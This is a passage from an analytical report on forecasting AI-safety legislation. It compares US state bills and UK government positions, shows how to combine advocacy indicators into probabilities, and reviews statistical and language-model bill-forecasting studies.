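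Ministers remained unwilling to legislate at home. At Labour's autumn conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence because it lacked the data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train such models. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan had overstated the law. Developers who copy material without permission risk being sued by its owners, which is very different from a ban on training.

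In a report on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI law and gave the government two months to reply. The government replied on 20 November and stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The report had looked like a better sign than Sobel's bill that some AI law would pass, but this first response was discouraging.

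Ten days later, Burnham's tone had changed considerably. On 30 November the prime minister told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question him, that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public. Burnham wants G20 countries to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. When asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first.

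*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript that helps explain the shift. Burnham, the prime minister, read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also mentioned conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and a surge in cyberattacks that used AI. Byrne, the MP asking the questions, said the principles echoed a report that MPs had published about two weeks earlier. By Burnham's own account, expert advice and recent events mattered most, but politicians don't always know or admit what changed their minds, and ControlAI's campaign may have made the subject more familiar.

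None of these steps is enacted policy on frontier AI. The manifesto promise and the four principles are statements of intent. The refusal to support Sobel's bill leaves the law unchanged, and the Cabinet committee organises the government's work. The Manchester Compact doesn't exist yet, and G20 agreements usually aren't legally binding. The government plans to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will cover data centres, but Burnham conceded that it doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

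The November statement makes an international declaration on AI more likely, but its effect on the chance of a domestic law is less clear. Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027. If a bill has to wait for that agreement, Parliament is unlikely to pass one before 2028. But Burnham also accepted that governments might need to introduce safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter.

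### Comparing the cases

| Case | Visible six to twelve months before | Visible later | Position of the governor or government | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | A sponsor and a text | Large majorities, famous supporters, heavy coverage; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed | Warned against over-regulation in May 2024, critical of the bill in September | Vetoed, September 2024 |
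| California SB 53 | Same sponsor, narrow first text, no floor vote | Passage by both houses, Anthropic's endorsement | Governor's advisers favoured transparency in March 2025 | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Passage by both houses | Negotiations over a new text | Wanted California's text instead | Signed, December 2025; weakened, March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar laws in two other states | Testimony, support from OpenAI and Anthropic, votes of 52–5 and 110–0 | Promised in May 2026 to sign | Signed, July 2026 |
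| Federal bar on state AI laws | Nothing | House passage; letters against it from officials of both parties | White House in favour | Senate removed it 99–1, July 2025 |
| British binding rules | More than 100 supporters on ControlAI's list, two Lords debates | Sobel's bill, letter from over 70 parliamentarians, committee report | Refused a ban in September 2026; put international principles first in November | No AI bill by December 2026 |

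The indicators that campaigns usually report predicted poorly at the six-month mark. Britain had the longest list of named supporters and still has no bill, while Illinois, where the useful evidence came from other states, had a law within months. This is partly because a state legislature can take a bill from its first hearing to a final vote in a few months, so many of the indicators don't exist yet when a donor is deciding on a one-year grant.

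Legislative votes also didn't distinguish the bills that became law from those that didn't, because all four state bills passed both houses comfortably. Passage is still a useful indicator, since most bills never get that far and a bill on a governor's desk is far more likely to become law than one in committee. But once a bill has passed, the size of its majority does little to predict enactment unless legislators are prepared to override a veto.

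Sponsors and publicity were no better at predicting which bills became law. Wiener sponsored one bill that failed and one that was enacted, and SB 1047 failed despite attracting more endorsements and coverage than most campaigns do.

The position of AI companies looks like a more promising indicator. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported the Illinois bill, and Anthropic moved from cautious approval of SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53. Companies may have supported the later bills because those bills were milder, or because the companies expected them to pass anyway. Companies can also lose, as supporters of the ten-year bar did in the Senate.

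Among these indicators, the view of the governor or government matched the outcomes best. Newsom vetoed the bill he had criticised and signed one that followed his advisers' report. Hochul got most of the changes she wanted, Pritzker kept his promise to sign, and British ministers have not introduced a bill that they do not yet want. The White House's defeat over state laws suggests that the executive's view matters most when the executive controls the next step. A governor can veto a bill and British ministers control most of the Commons' time, but a president cannot make the Senate keep a provision. This explanation is based on the same outcomes it explains, so it needs testing on new cases.

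Even a reliable sign can come too late to be useful. Newsom's clearest criticism of SB 1047 came 12 days before the veto, and Pritzker's promise came 40 days before the signing. SB 53 was the only case where forecasters had good public evidence of the governor's thinking six months ahead. A governor's view also depends on the bill's text, so it can change during a campaign. A sponsor who removes audits may win the governor's support but lose the part of the bill that the campaign cared about most.

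Six cases chosen after their outcomes were known cannot establish a success rate. Three of the four state bills became law, but even if the four were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 19% to over 99%. The four are far from a random sample, since they are well known because they reached a governor's desk, and the comparison leaves out all the bills on catastrophic risk that died in committee.

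A better test would start with every state bill on catastrophic AI risk since 2023, including the forgotten ones. Researchers would record each bill's sponsors, company positions and governor's statements as of a fixed date, such as 60 days after introduction, before looking up the results. They could do the same now for the FRONTIER Act and Labour's promise, whose outcomes are still unknown.

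## Combining indicators into a forecast

None of the indicators that campaigns usually report reliably predicted, six months ahead, whether those AI laws would pass. Combining several weak indicators can still produce a better forecast than using any one alone, if they provide different information and the forecaster knows which stage of lawmaking each affects.

### A scale of commitment

Some campaigners already rank what lawmakers do. CARE's *Advocacy Scorecards* (2021) describes a scorecard, developed by the aid charity with the Aspen Institute, that gives each action one to five points. Asking for information about an issue earns few points, speaking about it in public earns more, and drafting or funding a policy earns the most. *Evaluating Advocacy for Policy Implementation* (Dilliplane, 2017) reports on a pilot version for government officials that scored 29 actions.

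The points reflect CARE's priorities rather than evidence about which actions tend to precede laws. If staff simply add them up, five requests for information can equal one drafted bill. It is safer to record only the furthest step that each lawmaker has reached. For a campaign like ControlAI's in the UK, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Who could have taken it | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
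| Attend a briefing | Every lawmaker the campaign invited | 126 first briefings with a parliamentarian present by February 2026 |
| Sign the statement | Nearly any lawmaker outside the government | 125 signatures by May 2026 |
| Speak in public | The same group, though debates have few places | 20 public statements after briefings |
| Sponsor a bill or amendment | One MP and up to 11 colleagues for a ten minute rule bill; any MP outside the government for an amendment | 11 co-sponsors reported for the shutdown amendment |
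| Vote against their party | MPs whose party opposes the measure, if there is a vote | No vote on a ban yet |
| Use ministerial power | A few ministers | The government opposes a ban |

García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it. Steps after a public stance are stronger signals because they take more time or carry more political risk. But lawmakers can skip steps. For example, a minister who had never signed anything could still put a ban into a government bill.

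The middle column is needed because a count means little without the number of people who could have added to it. Eleven co-sponsors would fill every place on a ten minute rule bill, but they are a small share of the MPs who could have backed an amendment. No MP has voted against their party for a ban, but none has had the chance, so that zero shouldn't count against the campaign. García Martínez also writes that "an increasing number" of parliamentarians speak openly about the need for a prohibition. That could mean a rise from two to four or from 20 to 40, and a forecaster would also want to know how many had a chance to speak but didn't.

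### Weighting by power

*Measuring Political Will* (Stachowiak, Afflerback and Howlett) describes political will as a combination of a decision-maker's opinion, how strongly they hold it, and how important the issue is to them. The scale of commitment roughly tracks all three, but it leaves out whether the person can act on the issue.

Evaluators at the Harvard Family Research Project developed a method that accounts for policymakers' power, partly because counts of bills and co-sponsors seemed inadequate. Coffman and Reed explain in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* that at least three to five advocates rate each policymaker's support and influence from one to four. The influence rating depends on six criteria, such as belonging to the majority party or sitting on a key committee. The advocates also rate their confidence from one to three. Confidence is rated lowest when, for example,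 a lawmaker's staff say they "love the issue" in a small meeting where they feel pressure to be positive. Many reports of friendly briefings would probably get the same rating.

In Coffman and Reed's example, advocates rated every member of a state legislature. This supplies the missing denominator, the total number of legislators, but takes a lot of work. The consultancy Itad suggests that a small organisation can track about 30 champions. A British campaign with few staff could start with the ministers and officials who control the next step, and add a random sample of other policymakers.

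The support scale is flawed for forecasting because its lowest rating covers both active opponents and people who have never mentioned the issue. If an evaluator multiplied support by influence, a hostile committee chair would score 4 (1 × 4), the same as a devoted backbencher with little influence (4 × 1). Opponents should get negative scores. PolicyMaker, a political analysis tool, avoids this problem by estimating a policy's feasibility from how many players mobilise on each side and how powerful and committed they are.

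Even a score with negative numbers can mislead when one person can block a law. In Britain, friendly backbenchers usually can't outweigh a hostile minister, but adding up scores treats them as if they could. It is better to treat the minister's decision as a separate stage. Suppose, for illustration, that ministers have a 2% chance of giving a ban parliamentary time, and that it would then have an 80% chance of passing. The overall chance is 1.6%. If new backbench supporters raised the 80% to 95%, the total would reach only 1.9%. If ministers became twice as likely to give it time, the total would double to 3.2%. Backbenchers can change ministers' minds, but the forecaster should look for evidence of that in what ministers do.

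### Counting the same supporters once

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* lists briefings, supporters, House of Lords debates and Canadian hearings side by side. These are not four separate signs of progress, because many of the same people contributed to the British totals. One person, Alex Sobel, signed ControlAI's statement, drafted the shutdown amendment and introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. A forecaster who already knew that Sobel was a committed supporter would learn less from the bill than from his signature.

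Likelihood ratios show how much combining indicators can change a forecast. In an invented example, 100 signatures appear before 60% of successes and 20% of failures, a ratio of 3. A bill introduction appears before 90% of successes and 45% of failures, a ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 6, which would raise a base rate of 1% to 5.7%.

A campaign with 100 signatures can usually find someone to introduce a bill, whether or not it eventually wins. Suppose that, among campaigns with that many signatures, 95% of the successes and 80% of the failures had a bill. The likelihood ratio for having a bill is then only about 1.2 (95/80). The correct combined ratio for the signatures and the bill is about 3.6, which gives a forecast of 3.5%.

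An indicator adds most when it comes from people with different reasons to act, such as an opposition leader or a major AI company.

### Three routes to a law

A British ban could become law through a private member's bill, an amendment to a government bill, or a government bill written for the purpose. Call the chances of success p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be:

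1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Each bracket is the chance that one route fails. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that all three fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of a law.

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. They are for a law by the end of 2029 that bans the development of superintelligence.

| Scenario | Private member's bill | Amendment | Government bill | Chance of a law |
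| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 6.4% |
| Private member's bill twice as likely | 1% | 1% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Amendment twice as likely | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 7.4% |
| Government bill twice as likely | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 11.3% |
| No chance of a government bill | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 1.5% |

Most of the total probability comes from the government route, so a forecaster should spend most of their time working out what ministers want. A campaign could double the chances of its private member's bill and still raise the total by only half a percentage point.

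All three routes have to lead to the same outcome. The shutdown amendment would not have banned anything, so its passage would not count here. A forecast of any binding rule on frontier AI could include it, but all three percentages would then need to be higher.

The routes are not independent, because ministers influence all of them. As an extreme case, suppose no route can succeed unless ministers come to favour a ban, and there is a 10% chance that they do. If they do, the three routes' chances rise to 5%, 10% and 50%, which keeps each route's overall chance at its starting figure. At least one route then has a 57% chance of succeeding, so the overall chance of a law is 10% of 57%, or 5.7%, slightly below the 6.4% from the formula.

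The formula can't be off by much when the chances are this small, because the total must be between the largest of the three (5%) and their sum (6.5%), however the routes are related. With three routes at 30% each, the formula gives 66%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

The connection between the routes matters more when there is news. If ministers convincingly ruled out a ban until 2030, a forecaster who treated the routes as independent would drop the government bill from the forecast but still give the other two routes a combined 1.5% chance. If the routes were completely dependent on each other, all three chances would fall to zero. One route can also replace another, since a government that brings in its own bill leaves backbenchers little reason to continue with theirs.

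### How well models forecast bills

Statistical models trained on past bills give some idea of how accurate a combined forecast can be. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, tested one on 68,863 bills in Congress from 2001 to 2015, predicting the outcomes in each Congress after training only on earlier ones. About 4% of the bills became law, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right about 96% of the time. Nay therefore measured how often the model ranked a randomly chosen law above a randomly chosen failed bill. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect model would score 1.

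Using information available when a bill was introduced, the model scored 0.85. It scored 0.76 with the bill's text alone and 0.83 with only facts about the sponsor, committee, timing and subject. Whether the sponsor's party held the majority was one of the strongest signals. The score rose to 0.96 with the latest version of each bill, but a forecaster could not have had that version at introduction. The text of 87% of bills never changed because the bills never advanced, so a revised text was a sign of progress.

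Ranking bills well is also easier than giving accurate probabilities. Nay used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for a law, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better. A forecast based only on the past enactment rate scored 0.035, and the full model, applied when bills were introduced, scored 0.029, about 17% lower.

The Affordable Care Act began as a short bill about housing taxes for members of the armed forces, and Congress later replaced its text with a 906-page health care reform. Nay's model gave the bill a 23% chance of enactment at introduction and 60% in its final form, so the 23% was a forecast for the housing tax bill, not for health care reform. An AI safety law could pass in the same way, under a bill number that no campaign was watching.

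Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*, used about a million state bills to predict which would reach the floor. This is much easier to predict than enactment because 41% of bills reach the floor. Always guessing the more common result in each state was right 68% of the time. Their models were right 86% of the time using what was known at introduction, and 94% when later votes, amendments and committee decisions were included. Information about the committee was more useful than information about sponsors, which was slightly more useful than the bill's title and description.

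The importance of each feature differed a great deal between states. Bipartisan sponsorship was among the five most important sponsor features in Missouri and Virginia but ranked below 200th in Minnesota and Wisconsin, so a rule of thumb from one legislature may be useless in another. Unlike Nay, Eidelman and colleagues didn't test their models only on sessions later than the training data, so the accuracy they report may be somewhat higher than real forecasts would achieve.

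The most relevant test for AI policy is *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui et al., 2026), which asked language models to predict whether AI measures from around the world would pass. It scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of adopted measures and the share of failed measures that a model predicts correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The measure alone | 0.80 |
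| The jurisdiction alone | 0.86 |
| The measure and dated earlier events | 0.89 |
| The measure and simulated discussion among affected groups | 0.96 (contaminated) |

Knowing only where a measure came from predicted passage better than having a language model read about it. Passage rates differ so much between places that a model can score well without any information about the individual bill. In the US Congress, for example, Le and colleagues found that 14 of 558 AI-related bills since 2015 had become law (2.5%). The dated events helped the forecasts because they showed the political timing and pressure around a measure.

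Le and colleagues call the 0.96 score contaminated because the results could have been in the model's training data. Their benchmark summaries also revealed the outcome of most US bills. When they supplied only the titles of 329 US bills, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. This doesn't show that language models can't forecast bills, because a title contains little information and the models tested were several generations behind the best ones available by late 2026.

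Le and colleagues could not run a clean test on past bills. Even a model whose training data supposedly ended in September 2021 correctly recalled four of six facts from 2023 or later, and they found only three measures that had definitely failed and were new enough to be unfamiliar to it. They have instead kept 68 dated predictions, which they can score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

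People who test indicators on old campaigns risk using information from after the date of the forecast. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked about 390 forecasting questions and found that searches limited to pages from before a given date often returned later information, which made forecasts look much more accurate than they were. A researcher rating how strong the Big Ask looked in 2005 could easily read a page that mentions the 2008 Climate Change Act. It is safer to use copies of pages archived at the time.

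None of these models used campaigns' own counts of meetings or signatures, so they are a good baseline for testing those counts. Researchers could take a model's forecasts for several hundred bills, add the number of signatures each campaign had at the time as a predictor, and see whether the Brier score improved. If it didn't, the signature counts would have added no useful information beyond the sponsor, committee and jurisdiction.

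### Reports that outsiders can test

To make such tests possible, campaigns would do best to publish in advance what they expect to happen, by when, and how likely they think it is. For example, a campaign might give a 20% chance that ten Labour MPs will vote for an AI amendment against the government's wishes by the end of 2027. One such forecast proves little, but 30 would show whether the campaign judges its prospects accurately. Publishing forecasts would also commit the campaign to a definition of a win before the result is known.

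Lists of supporters should show when each person joined and left. An outsider could then check whether ControlAI's supporters signed before or after a major AI incident, and whether early supporters did more than later ones. Adding the dates would take almost no work because the names are already public.

Refusals are harder to publish. Naming everyone who declined to sign would make it awkward for them to change their minds, and the campaign might lose future meetings. It would also give opponents a list of undecided lawmakers to visit. In its advice on a separate scorecard for communities, CARE warns that officials may see public scoring as antagonistic. A campaign could avoid most of these problems by reporting how many lawmakers it invited, met and asked to sign, and how many agreed, declined or never replied, without naming those who declined.

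Some of the best evidence comes from private conversations. ControlAI, for example, has announced that it presented a full draft bill to No 10. A forecaster would learn more from the reply than from the announcement, but officials might stop talking to a group that published what they said. Removing names may not hide who spoke, because Buffardi and colleagues found that the same small group of people often works on an issue for years and readers can guess who said what. A campaign could instead give dated notes to a university or auditor, which would release them after five years or use them only to score forecasts.

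Campaigns should also ask outsiders for forecasts, since outsiders have less reason to be optimistic. Coffman and Reed describe interviews with "bellwethers", influential people who follow many policy issues. At least half should have no special connection to the subject of the interview, and none should know the subject beforehand. The interviewer first asks which three issues are at the top of the agenda, and later how likely a policy is to become law within five years. Evaluators interviewed 40 people about universal preschool in California in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008. Coffman and Reed say bellwethers' opinions have predictive value but don't report how their predictions turned out. Campaigns could find out by asking each person for a percentage and checking five years later whether the policy became law.

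A group that publishes its refusals and failed forecasts will look worse than a rival that publishes only its successes. Funders could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same figures from every group they support.
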